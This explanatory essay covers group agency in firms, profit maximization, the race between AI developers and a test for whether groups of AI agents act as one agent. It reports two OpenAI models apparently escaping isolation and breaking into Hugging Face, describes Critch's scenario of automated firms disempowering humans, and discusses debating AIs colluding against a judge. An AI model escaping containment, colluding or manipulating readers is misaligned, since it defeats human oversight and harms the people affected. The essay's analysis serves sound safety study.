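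Members can exploit such procedures. If Rosa knows that the votes on the criteria will settle the matter, she can pretend to doubt that the safety measure works. That makes two votes to one against it, and she keeps her pay. The group now officially believes that the measure is useless, though most of its members don't. *Accounting for groups* raises a similar doubt with data from a powerful international regulatory board. The board's decisions violated each of List and Pettit's conditions, and the behaviour of individual members straightforwardly explained every case. Group agents may still exist, but this means that a consistent record of decisions isn't enough to identify one. An investigator also has to know how the members reached those decisions.

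### The mask

A company is a person in law, but that doesn't settle the matter in French's favour. As Gindis explains in *Legal Personhood and the Firm*, a legal person is anything that can hold legal rights and duties. The word "person" comes from the Latin *persona*, an actor's mask. A slave in early Rome was a human being but not a legal person, while ships, temples and idols have been legal persons without anyone having to credit them with intentions. Gindis cites the philosopher John Dewey, who said that asking whether legal persons have the properties of ordinary persons is as irrelevant as arguing about whether a dry wine has the properties of dry solids.

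He thinks that Jensen and Meckling did lasting damage by treating legal personality as an idea that leads people to talk nonsense. Legal personality has a practical purpose. Because the company owns its machines, a founder who leaves can't take them along, and a customer can rely on a ten-year contract even if everyone who signed it resigns. A bank deciding whether to lend to the company has to know which assets back the loan, so it needs to distinguish the inside of the firm from the outside, even though Jensen and Meckling wrote that doing so makes little sense.

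For Gindis, a company's entry in the register is the evidence that it is a legal person, but the entry doesn't show whether it has goals of its own. A shell company with no staff is a legal person, while a smuggling ring with a leader and a long-term plan may be a group agent without being a legal person. Simon Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, describes theories on which a corporation is shorthand for its members, a creation of the state or something real with interests of its own. He quotes Dewey's observation that courts do their work without agreeing on any of these theories. Gindis's account is compatible with both Jensen and Meckling's and List and Pettit's views on whether companies have goals.

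### Survival of the profitable

Economists usually assume that firms maximize profit. A famous defence of this assumption doesn't require firms to try to do so. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, imagines thousands of travellers setting out from Chicago on roads picked at random, only one of which has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where people will still be driving later, although none of them planned their route. If someone moves the petrol to another road, the pattern of traffic will change even if no driver changes course.

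Alchian cautioned that firms need only make a profit to survive, not the largest possible profit, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if all the runners are loafing. Long survival doesn't prove skill either. He borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss loses the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and if the players left the game to their heirs, about a dozen pairs would still be playing after a thousand years.

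Milton Friedman made a bolder claim in 1953. He argued that businesses prosper and expand if they happen to act as well-informed profit maximizers would, while other businesses lose resources, so economists may treat the survivors as maximizers. *Special Issue Introduction*, an overview of evolutionary ideas in the study of organizations, notes that Alchian's version implies only that the survivors will be better than their rivals. If no existing firm maximizes profit, selection can't produce one that does.

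Selection can also be very slow. Take two firms of equal size, one growing by 5 per cent a year and the other by 4 per cent. After *t* years the faster firm's share of their combined size is

1 / (1 + (1.04/1.05)^*t*).

| Years | Share of the faster firm |
|---|---|
| 10 | 52% |
| 50 | 62% |
| 100 | 72% |
| 200 | 87% |

After 50 years the faster firm has only about 62 per cent. By then both firms have probably changed their managers several times, and whatever made one of them better may have left with somebody. Selection works much faster on firms that lose money and close, but large differences persist among those that stay open. In 2004 Chad Syverson found that in a typical narrowly defined American manufacturing industry, a plant near the top of the range made almost twice as much from the same inputs as one near the bottom.

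Friedman's argument also depends on a link between profit and growth. Sidney Winter began work on this link in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964) and continued it with Richard Nelson. In their model, firms fund expansion from retained profits, prices are fixed and every firm has access to the same technology, so the profit maximizers grow fastest and take over. Nelson and Winter realized that this might fail if prices could move, because the most profitable way to run a firm might change with market conditions.

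In *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, Blume and Easley (2002) allowed prices to move and found that a profit maximizer that consistently earns a higher return than another firm will drive it out if the two firms' owners are equally patient. Patience matters because an owner who spends the profits can't reinvest them. Suppose one firm turns every $100 into $114 in a year and its owner leaves 92 per cent of that in the business. It starts the next year with $104.88. A worse-run firm turns $100 into only $110, but its owner leaves in 96 per cent, so it starts with $105.60. If this continues, the worse-run firm will end up with nearly the whole market.

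Even when only profit maximizers survive, the economy may not settle into the efficient outcome described in textbooks. As the most profitable firms expand, they push down the price of what they sell, and firms using another technology may become more profitable. In some of Blume and Easley's examples, these shifts continue forever, and output cycles or fluctuates chaotically around the efficient level. They also found that selection works less well when firms raise money from investors, because investors who are too optimistic can grow richer instead of poorer and keep a badly run firm in business indefinitely.

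Luck can also lead selection to favour firms that don't maximize profit. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) describes a result by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner about firms whose profits are uncertain. A firm that maximizes the expected value of its dividends pays out everything above a certain reserve. The reserve never grows beyond that level, so a long enough run of bad years will eventually bankrupt the firm. A more cautious firm that hoards cash is worth less to its owners but is more likely to survive.

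### Money left on the shelf

The theory allows for many firms that make less money than they could, and economists have found some. In "Uniform Pricing in U.S. Retail Chains" (2019), Stefano DellaVigna and Matthew Gentzkow studied prices at 73 American chains of supermarkets, drugstores and discount stores, with more than 22,000 shops between them. They estimated how sharply shoppers at each shop cut back when a price rises. A chain can charge more where shoppers care less about price, but most chains charged almost the same in every neighbourhood, rich or poor. DellaVigna and Gentzkow estimated that this cost the median chain $16 million a year in profit.

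A small example shows how a chain could overlook a loss like this. A box of cereal costs the chain $2. At a price of *p* dollars, the shop in the rich neighbourhood sells 100 × (6 − *p*) boxes a week and the shop in the poor one sells 100 × (5 − *p*). The best prices are $4 and $3.50, which earn weekly profits of $400 and $225. If the chain charges $3.75 in both shops, it earns $612.50 instead of $625. Each price is off by 25 cents, but the chain loses only 2 per cent of its profit, because profit changes very little near the best price. A loss this small is hard to notice and gives the chain's rivals little advantage.

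Some of the lost $16 million may not have been available. People in the industry told DellaVigna and Gentzkow that chains worried about their image, and customers might well have resented finding the same cereal cheaper across town. But people in the industry also mentioned managerial inertia. Profit maximization roughly predicted the differences in average prices between chains, but it failed to predict prices at the shops within each chain.

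Avner Strulov-Shlain found a pricing mistake that is harder to excuse as concern for the brand. In a 2023 study of 3,500 products at 25 American chains, he estimated that shoppers react to a rise from $4.99 to $5.00 as if the price had gone up by more than 20 cents. The chains evidently knew something about this, since they set many prices ending in 99. But they priced as if the effect were much smaller, which he calculated lost them 1 to 4 per cent of their gross profit.

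These estimates come from existing sales, but Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra had a randomized experiment. The recruitment website ZipRecruiter had been charging small businesses $99 a month, and it offered new customers randomly chosen prices between $19 and $399. Dubé and Misra reported in 2023 that the best single price would have raised the expected profit from these customers by 55 per cent. The company went on to charge $249. Its old price was far from maximizing profit, so an as-if goal of profit would have predicted that price badly. Yet the company paid for an experiment to find a better price and acted on the result, as we would expect if somebody there had profit as a held goal.

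In a randomized experiment published in 2013, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues gave some textile plants near Mumbai several months of free advice from management consultants on practices such as tracking stock and maintaining machines before they broke down. Productivity at these plants rose by 17 per cent within a year. The owners had already wanted to make money, but many hadn't heard of these practices or didn't believe they would be profitable.

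At a large American airline, one department draws up the list of possible fares for a route, and another forecasts demand and decides how many seats to sell at each fare. Ali Hortaçsu and colleagues reported in 2024 that this division of work led to prices that were much less profitable than they could have been, but that made sense given what each department was allowed to decide. This supports Jensen and Meckling, because nobody planned the resulting fares. It also supports French, because the fares came from the company's decision structure and would probably have stayed the same if everyone in both departments had been replaced.

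### What company law requires

The legal duty to maximize profit is much weaker than people often claim. In Delaware, directors must be loyal to the company and its shareholders and must take reasonable care to inform themselves. If they do both, the courts rarely second-guess a business decision, even a bad one. When directors decide to sell control of the company for cash, a stricter rule requires them to seek the best price they can reasonably get.

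Other American states take a similar approach. In the 1960s the Chicago Cubs were the only major-league baseball team that played no home games at night. A shareholder, William Shlensky, sued. He said the team was losing money and that its president, Philip Wrigley, refused to install floodlights because he thought baseball was a daytime sport and night games would harm the neighbourhood. An Illinois court threw out the case in 1968. It reasoned that a decline in the neighbourhood might hurt the team in the long run, and that the decision belonged to the directors unless there was fraud, illegality or a conflict of interest.

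Directors get into trouble mainly when they announce that they are not working for the shareholders. Henry Ford told a court that his company had made enough money and should share its success with the public through cheaper cars. In 1919 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that a business corporation exists primarily for the profit of its stockholders and made Ford's company pay a dividend of about $19 million. But it let him build the new factory that the stockholders suing him had opposed. In 2010 a Delaware judge struck down a scheme by craigslist's founders to protect the website's public-spirited culture from eBay, a part owner. He said they couldn't use it to put that culture ahead of the company's economic value. Most of the site's advertisements were free, and he didn't order the founders to start charging for them.

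British law requires directors to do what they believe in good faith will promote the success of the company for the benefit of its members, while considering employees, suppliers, the community and the environment. Since 2013, Delaware has let companies choose a looser duty by registering as public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. Anthropic and OpenAI have both taken this form.

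The law therefore specifies whom directors work for, but not how hard they must pursue profit. A board may lawfully try to earn every dollar it can, but it can usually also find a lawful reason to forgo some profit, for example by scheduling its team's baseball games in the afternoon.

### Which firms are after profit?

The clearest evidence that some firms pursue profit comes from kidney dialysis. In a 2020 study, Paul Eliason and colleagues followed more than 1,200 independent American clinics that large chains bought. The buildings and many of the patients stayed the same, but the clinics soon began to behave like the rest of the chain. They gave bigger doses of drugs for which Medicare, the public insurer, paid well. They replaced nurses with cheaper technicians and put fewer patients on the waiting list for a transplant, which would have ended their need for dialysis. After the takeovers,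 more patients were hospitalized and more died.

In 2011 Medicare stopped paying separately for the most important of these drugs and included it in a fixed fee for each treatment. The drug was now a cost to the clinic, and doses across the industry fell. New safety advice from the drug regulator that year also contributed to the fall. Someone who assumed that the chains were maximizing profit would have predicted both the rise and the fall, while someone who assumed that they simply believed in high doses would not have predicted the fall.

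Treating firms as if they maximize profit thus works fairly well for predicting which way they will move when a cost, a tax or a payment rule changes. It works much less well for predicting the exact price of a box of cereal, and it can fail completely when the owner wants something other than profit. Selection makes firms behave enough like profit maximizers to fix these failures only where rivals are numerous, losses drive firms out of business and conditions stay the same for long enough.

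A company has profit as a goal when somebody sets a profit target, measures the result and changes the methods or the managers when the result disappoints. That is true of the dialysis chains and ZipRecruiter, and probably of most trading firms and companies owned by private equity funds, but not of Wrigley's Cubs. Many large companies with scattered shareholders fall in between, since their managers pursue profit partly for their bonuses and partly to keep their jobs. The goal can also change as it passes down the ranks, as it did at Wells Fargo, where staff under pressure to meet sales targets opened accounts that customers hadn't asked for.

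The difference matters to anyone trying to change what a company does. If a chain overcharges poor neighbourhoods only because nobody has yet set prices shop by shop, showing the managers the figures may be enough to change this. If a company is pursuing profit as a goal, a regulator who stops one profitable practice should expect its managers to look for another.

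## Does a race between AI developers drive itself?

The leaders of some AI companies now ask others to slow them down. They say they would prefer a slower pace but that competition stops any one of them from choosing it. On Lex Fridman's podcast in 2023, the physicist Max Tegmark blamed this pressure on Moloch. He called the contest a "suicide race" rather than an arms race, because everybody loses if anybody's AI gets out of control. Liv Boeree, a former professional poker player, also brought up Moloch in a TED talk on AI that year.

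The people who run AI companies usually describe the race without mentioning Moloch. Elon Musk told an audience of young programmers in June 2025 that he had dragged his feet over AI until he saw that it would happen with or without him. A year later Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, compared the situation to driving a car with only an accelerator, telling CNN, "I don't have a brake pedal" (Quartz, 2026). Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, telling the UN Security Council that September: "No leader, no company, and no nation can manage this alone."

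If they are right, the race is a multipolar trap like the fish farmers' lake. But saying it can't stop also gives a company an excuse to carry on. PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) cites experts who said the two companies also seemed to want public favour and a chance to set their own safety rules. The companies' decisions are better evidence of whether they can stop than their speeches are.

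### Even odds of disaster

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The other teams' precautions don't affect this risk, because their AIs come too late.

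A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and winning with a safe AI is worth 1. A rival's safe victory is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity and ranges from 0, when a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, when it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. (Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, when nobody knew how hard AI would be.) The teams are then all in the same position and settle on the same *s*. If one of them shaves a tiny amount ε off its precautions, its chance of winning goes up by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth *se* more to it than a rival's win. But it would have won one race in *n* anyway, and those wins are now riskier by ε. So

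gain = ε × *se*/μ,

loss = ε × 1/*n*.

The teams go on cutting until the two are equal, at

*s* = μ/(*en*),

or take complete precautions if this comes to 1 or more.

Two teams are bitter rivals in this example, with *n* = 2, *e* = 1 and μ = 1. If both take complete precautions, there is never a disaster and each wins half the time, for an expected utility of 0.5. But a team that cuts its precautions by 0.01 gains about 0.01 from extra wins and loses about 0.005 from extra risk. Both teams have this incentive, so they keep cutting until their level of precautions, *s*, is 0.5. Each still wins half the time, but half of those wins end in disaster, so each team's expected utility falls to 0.25.

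| Teams | Enmity *e* | Range of capability μ | What teams know about capability | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | nothing | 50% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | nothing | 80% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | nothing | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | nothing | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | their own | 33% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | everyone's | 42% |

Extra rivals make things worse here because each team wins less often and so has less to lose by being careless. Lower enmity helps because losing to a careful rival is then less bad. A larger μ also helps because skill then decides most races, and teams can win few by skimping on safety.

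In this model, knowing more about the teams' capabilities makes the race more dangerous. With μ = 2, teams that know nothing take complete precautions, but a team that discovers it is weak can probably win only by skimping on safety. Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the runner-up can overtake only by choosing a level below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth almost *s* − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The runner-up therefore gains by overtaking if *s* is greater than Δ/*e*, so the leader can't be more careful than that without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake. A leader that is 0.3 ahead of a bitter rival (*e* = 1) will run a 70 per cent risk of disaster.

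Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams, building trust between them and, in some situations, keeping capabilities secret, though they admit secrecy can undermine trust. Nobody in the model wants a disaster, and the two bitter rivals would both gain from an enforceable agreement to take full precautions. But the model covers only one race with one winner and no regulator, and nobody has measured μ or *e* for the real contest. Real companies release one AI system after another, so they can react to an accident short of catastrophe.

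### Changing the cast

Nothing in the model depends on who the teams are. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes*, Critch (2021) uses the term "robust agent-agnostic process" for a process that tends to play out the same way whoever carries out each step. His everyday example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. Somebody who wanders off will catch up, and it doesn't matter much who walks in front. To keep one friend away, it may be easier to talk the whole group into going somewhere else. Critch counts the race to the bottom on safety among AI companies as another example, since a company that keeps its standards falls behind.

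His main illustration is a story about a "production web". Technology companies sell software that advises managers, and it gets so good that managers let it run their staff. Firms that don't automate fall behind. The automated firms trade more and more with one another, in materials, construction and power, until they need nothing from anyone else. They sell people plenty of goods at very low prices, so it is hard to convince a court that they are doing harm, and even their board members can't tell whether the firms are serving people or just keeping them quiet. Eventually the firms use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen. In a second version engineers lose their jobs before managers do, and in a third some banks automate themselves to keep up, but every version ends with human extinction.

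Critch describes competitive pressure as a control loop that favours faster producers and eliminates slower ones, and he advises readers not to treat it as an agent. He is therefore attributing a tendency to it rather than a goal. But he wrote all the versions himself, so their similar endings are no evidence that a real economy would end the same way. One commenter pointed out that large firms can stay inefficient for a long time, as the retail chains in the previous section did, and that customers might rebel.

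Paul Christiano and several other researchers objected that the software in the story is misaligned. An aligned automated manager would tell the board where things were heading and help it look for a way out. Christiano also thought that looking after people would cost an owner very little. Suppose most owners reinvest 99 per cent of their income, while one reinvests 95 per cent and spends the rest on human needs. If the growth rate of a fortune is proportional to the share of income reinvested, then by the time the others are 10,000 times richer, this owner is about 6,900 times richer. Carl Shulman, who had helped to build the race model, added that a handful of powerful governments control a large share of the world's economy and a larger share of its AI and computing industries. These governments are also used to regulating companies. If honest AI advisers told them that they were about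 to die, he argued, they would have strong reasons to make a deal.

Critch replied that alignment comes in degrees. He imagines each company's board telling its automated manager to check in less often, because the meetings slow the company down. The manager warns that it will then serve the board less well, and the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this. The race model lends him some support. Its teams know exactly what risk they are taking, so an honest adviser could tell them nothing new. The adviser would help only if it could also get the rivals to agree and keep their word.

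### The economy, culture and the state

The firms in Critch's story have goals, but Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of the economy, culture and the state "without any coordinated power-seeking". They think all three mostly serve people because they depend on people to function. This dependence may matter more than voting and boycotts, and it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

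Alexander worried that robots would leave coffee workers without wages, and the paper extends this worry to nearly all workers. It cites American figures in which pay for labour is about 60 per cent of GDP and consumer spending about 70 per cent. If AI does the work more cheaply, employers who insist on human staff lose business, and people's share of the spending shrinks. Companies will then make more of what other buyers want, such as data centres. These use land and energy that people also need, and the economy could boom while all this happens.

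Culture has depended on people because ideas needed human minds to spread. A movement that destroyed its followers tended to die out with them, but AI systems could go on repeating its message. The paper gives a small example of a pattern spreading through machines. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes produced a moody and hostile character called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text became part of later models' training data. A few lines of prompting were then enough to bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies, and this didn't require anyone to want Sydney to survive.

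Governments have needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gave them reasons to pay for schools and extend political rights. A government that could fund itself by taxing AI companies would have less reason to do either. Countries that depend on oil revenue are a rough test of this, and the results are mixed. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross found that oil wealth was associated with less democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over much longer periods and reported in 2011 that dependence on oil and minerals hadn't made them less democratic.

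Kulveit and colleagues think each of these changes makes the others harder to reverse. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on influencing the laws and public opinion that workers would rely on for protection. Nobody has to want the final result. A manager automates an office to cut costs, and a minister tries to attract an AI company to raise revenue. Kulveit and colleagues slip once, when they describe people at the mercy of economic forces "optimized for purposes beyond their understanding", because by their own account nobody needs to have such purposes.

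The weakest step is the claim that those who resist the pressure will eventually lose out to those who don't. Selection among firms can take many decades, as the growth figures in the previous section showed, and a law that binds every firm can remove the advantage of giving in. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios more broadly for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI.

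### Can talk of a race start one?

Progress may look unstoppable partly because people keep calling it a race. In "An AI Race for Strategic Advantage" (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge warned that this language could make governments and companies less willing to cooperate on safety and help start a race that didn't yet exist. In the model, such talk would raise *e*. With μ at 1, two teams that know nothing about capability take complete precautions when *e* is 0.5, but have a 50% chance of disaster when *e* is 1.

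Something like this happened with nuclear missiles. In his 1960 presidential campaign, John F. Kennedy claimed that the Soviet Union had pulled ahead. By the autumn of 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had only a handful of long-range missiles, far fewer than the United States. The United States still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union spent much of the decade catching up.

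Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, argued in *Time* in 2023 that AI may not be an arms race at all. She compared the developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by walking carefully, but someone might sprint for fear that somebody else will, and the ice could break under all of them. Each person still chooses whether to sprint, and sprinting may be a bad choice even for someone selfish.

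The usual reply is that the incentives remain whatever people call them. A farmer on the polluted lake would still gain $299 by switching off his filter, even if everyone called the lake a partnership. In the race model, lower enmity is enough to protect two teams but not five, which still have a 60 per cent chance of disaster with *e* at 0.5, μ at 1 and no knowledge of capability.

### What companies and governments did

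Google's behaviour in 2022 and 2023 fits this reply. It had demonstrated a chatbot called LaMDA in 2021 but kept it from the general public, partly because it might give false or offensive answers. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google announced a competitor within ten weeks. Google was reacting to a product its customers could use instead, and it would have had the same reason to react if nobody had mentioned a race. But Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, which was backing OpenAI, enjoyed the contest. He said he wanted people to know that "we made them dance".

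In March 2023 Tegmark's Future of Life Institute published a letter asking laboratories to pause for six months the training of anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. No leading laboratory agreed. Musk signed the letter a few weeks after registering his own AI company, xAI.

Amodei's change of mind is harder to explain by incentives alone. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, in January 2026, he called it untenable to stop AI or even slow it substantially, because authoritarian countries would carry on. By September he was asking for a slowdown himself. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) still warns of a commercial race to the bottom, so he can't have thought the competition had gone away. His first reason for wanting a slowdown is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. A sequel in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects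 the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with fixed odds of disaster, since the odds depend on what developers and governments do.

OpenAI did briefly slow down on its own. 杨 reports in *OpenAI与Anthropic联袂呼吁AI放缓与国际协调，与特朗普立场分歧* that the company temporarily halted some of its research and training after two of its models escaped from isolation in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Security Council that OpenAI had slowed down before and would do so again. Roytburg points out that this weakens the industry's usual argument that nobody can leave the race. But a short, partial pause after a public embarrassment is weak evidence that a company could stay behind its rivals for a year.

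Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, in the same month that Amodei called for a slowdown. According to a headline that accompanies 杨's article, the model came close to the company's Fable 5.1 in ability and cost about 40 per cent less. It may therefore have sharpened competition more than it extended what AI could do. Companies may also hesitate to slow down together because they could face antitrust suits. According to another headline there, plaintiffs brought such a suit that September against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others, accusing them of coordinating a slowdown.

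Governments could make such an agreement lawful and enforce it, and the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI several times in 2026. Talks in Beijing in May ended with nothing signed (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). In September the two countries held an official dialogue on AI and agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* calls this a useful step but no major breakthrough. After a summit in Shenzhen in November, the US government said both presidents believed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The summit also did not settle the two countries' disputes over AI chips and export controls (Ng, 2026, *Trump,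 Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

Rival governments can evidently negotiate about AI while they compete over it. But none of these steps slows anyone down, and it isn't clear that either government wants a slower pace. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and then posted that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is". Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi said AI should remain under human control, which doesn't commit China to slowing down either.

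A race is a trap only if its participants would rather be out of it. Amodei and Altman say they would, but Trump's government seems to want rapid progress in AI. Trump doesn't think he needs a treaty that would make it safe for everyone to slow down, so somebody would have to change his mind first, or wait for a successor who sees it differently. On Critch's account, replacing one participant should make little difference, but a government that can tax or close every laboratory in its country has far more influence over the race than one walker has over the group's choice of restaurant.

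## How can one test whether a group of AI agents acts as one agent?

Someone who wants to stop a group of AI agents from doing something may not know whether they are dealing with one party or many, whereas a government that wants to slow the AI race at least knows which companies to approach. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes possible "group agents", such as companies run entirely by AI, whose goals could differ from those of every AI inside them. Developers might build such groups on purpose, or they might grow out of ordinary trade in AI services.

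The most developed test, by Jørgensen and colleagues, counts a group as one agent if treating it as one rational agent with a goal predicts what it does. Like Dennett's intentional stance, this test judges a description by its predictions. *Agency from a causal perspective*, by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, similarly describes agency in single systems as acting as if trying to direct the world in some particular direction.

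### Change something and see

Suppose a hospital leaves buying supplies to three AI agents. One tracks the stock, one compares prices and one places the orders. Every Monday the team orders gloves from the same supplier. A careful buyer who wanted to keep the shelves full as cheaply as possible would do the same, but so would a machine that could place only that one order. If the supplier doubled its price, the careful buyer would go elsewhere. If the team keeps placing the old order, it was a mistake to treat it as a careful buyer, even if doing so had correctly predicted its earlier orders.

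Jørgensen and colleagues turn this idea into mathematics by comparing two models. The detailed model contains every agent, what each one can observe, the rule by which it acts and how that rule would change if the other rules did. The simple model puts one imaginary agent in their place. Two translations connect the models. The first, τ, turns events in the detailed model into events in the simple one, for example by combining what the three agents do into a single purchase. The second, ω, does the same for changes that somebody makes from outside, such as a price rise. The simple model is a valid summary if, for every change *y* that ω covers,

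τ(what the group does after *y*) = what the imaginary agent does after ω(*y*).

If outcomes are partly random, their probabilities in the simple model must match those in the group. The test includes the case where nothing is changed, so the simple model must also correctly predict how the group normally behaves.

The translation ω need not cover every possible change. The hospital's team might act as one buyer when prices change but stop doing so when somebody reprograms one of its members. A claim that a group is one agent therefore means little without a list of the changes it covers.

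The imaginary agent must also have a goal, meaning that its choices are always the best ones according to some utility function. Since a constant utility function fits any behaviour, Jørgensen and colleagues define a non-trivial agent, which must follow different rules in at least two circumstances. This excludes Dennett's lectern and other things that never adapt, but it doesn't exclude constant utility functions. A team that responded to each price rise by picking a new supplier at random would still pass as an agent that is indifferent to every outcome. The tester must therefore also name a goal that would rule out some behaviour.

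### The actor and the critic

The members of a group can act as one agent without any of them having the group's goal. For example, a common way to train an AI by trial and error uses two parts, an actor that chooses what to do and a critic that predicts how much reward each choice will bring. Training pushes the critic to predict accurately and the actor to choose whatever the critic rates highest, so the two together seek reward although neither part aims at it.

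A website might use such a pair to choose between two adverts, with a click as the reward. The first advert makes 20 per cent of readers anxious and the second makes 60 per cent anxious. Anxious readers click 10 per cent of the time and calm readers 5 per cent, so 6 per cent of readers click the first advert and 8 per cent click the second. The critic learns these two click rates, and the actor shows the second advert.

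Suppose that the website changes its layout, and anxious readers click only 2 per cent of the time. The figures become 4.4 and 3.2 per cent. Once the critic has learned them, the actor switches to the first advert. A single agent that wanted clicks would have made the same choices as the pair, both before and after the change. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this match holds whatever the probabilities are. Kenton and colleagues had already suggested that the pair could be viewed as a single agent, but they hadn't explained why this was legitimate.

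This matters for safety because inspecting each part separately gives the wrong answer. A standard method for finding what an agent has an incentive to influence suggests that neither the actor nor the critic has a reason to make readers anxious. The pair does have a reason if anxious readers click more. But the proof assumes that the critic has caught up with each change. The simple model also leaves the critic out, so we can't use it to predict what would happen if somebody tampered with the critic.

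Even agents that share a goal may not act as one agent. Suppose two agents each file a report in an old or a new format, and both want the highest joint score. They score 1 point if both use the old format, 2 points if both use the new one and nothing if the formats differ. If both are using the old format, neither can raise the score by switching alone, so they may stay with it forever. A single agent in charge of both reports would choose the new format. The pair fails the test because it has two stable outcomes, while the one-agent model predicts only one.

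Two agents would pass the test if each chose on the assumption that the other would adapt to its choice. Jørgensen and colleagues note that AI agents may interact with copies of themselves or be able to inspect one another's inner workings, so ways of reasoning that are unusual among people could matter for them. Two copies of one model might pass more easily than two different models would.

### Parts that never adapt

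Sometimes one can rule out a collective agent without running an experiment. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a group can't be a non-trivial agent if every part follows a fixed rule that stays the same even when the other parts' rules change. For example, a town's street lamps, each on its own timer, can't together act as an agent that saves electricity when the price rises.

The proof requires that every circumstance in the simple model correspond to some change that one could make to the real group. For any two circumstances, the parts follow the same rules under both corresponding changes, so they behave in the same way given what they observe. The imaginary agent must then behave in the same way too, so the agent is trivial.

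The simple model must also keep every detail of what the parts observe. Suppose a lamp comes on whenever it is dark, but the simple model records only whether it is day or evening. In a cloudy autumn the lamp will come on in more of the evenings, so it will seem to have adapted even though its rule has not changed.

Jørgensen and colleagues hope that results of this kind could help with debate, a safety method in which two AIs argue against each other in front of a judge. Debate protects the judge only if the AIs are real opponents, so it would be useful to prove that they can't be working together as one agent. The present result is less reassuring about language models than it sounds. A trained model that has stopped learning follows a fixed rule in the mathematical sense, because the same text always gives the same probabilities of each reply. But it can still read that a supplier has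 closed and order from another, so a group of such models could get around many obstacles without counting as a non-trivial agent.

### Five countries and three ways of deciding

To find out how well the test works when the match is only approximate, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens between them. Each country decides how much to pollute. If *q* is a country's own pollution and *Q* the world's total, each of its citizens has the utility

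*aq* − *bq*² − *dQ*²,

where *a*, *b* and *d* differ from person to person. Citizens gain from some pollution at home, but less and less as it grows, and they all suffer from the world's total.

Jørgensen and colleagues tested whether they could replace each simulated country's citizens with a single agent that had a utility function of the same shape. They made 1,000 random changes to how much citizens gained from pollution, as a tax or a campaign might, and used the results to train a neural network to translate each change into a new goal for each country. Then they made 500 new changes and compared the predictions with what the countries did. Their baseline was a prediction that the changes would have no effect.

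They repeated this with three ways of deciding, including median voting, where every citizen votes for a pollution level and the middle vote wins, and the random-dictator rule, where a citizen drawn by lot decides.

The third is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule. Everyone reports how much each outcome is worth to them, and the outcome with the highest total wins. Anyone whose report changed the result pays the amount that the change cost everyone else. For example, suppose that high pollution is worth $50 more than low pollution to Karl, while low pollution is worth $30 more to Ines and $10 more to Lena. High pollution wins by 50 to 40, and Karl pays the $40 that Ines and Lena lose. Ines could reverse the result by claiming that low pollution was worth $45 more to her, but she would then have to pay $40, the net loss to Karl and Lena, for something worth $30 to her. She therefore does best by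 reporting honestly, and so do the others.

| Way of deciding | Average error if one ignores the change | Average error if one treats countries as agents | Effect on the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 1.254 | 0.062 | 95.0% lower |
| Median voting | 1.248 | 0.142 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 4.645 | 5.077 | 9.3% higher |

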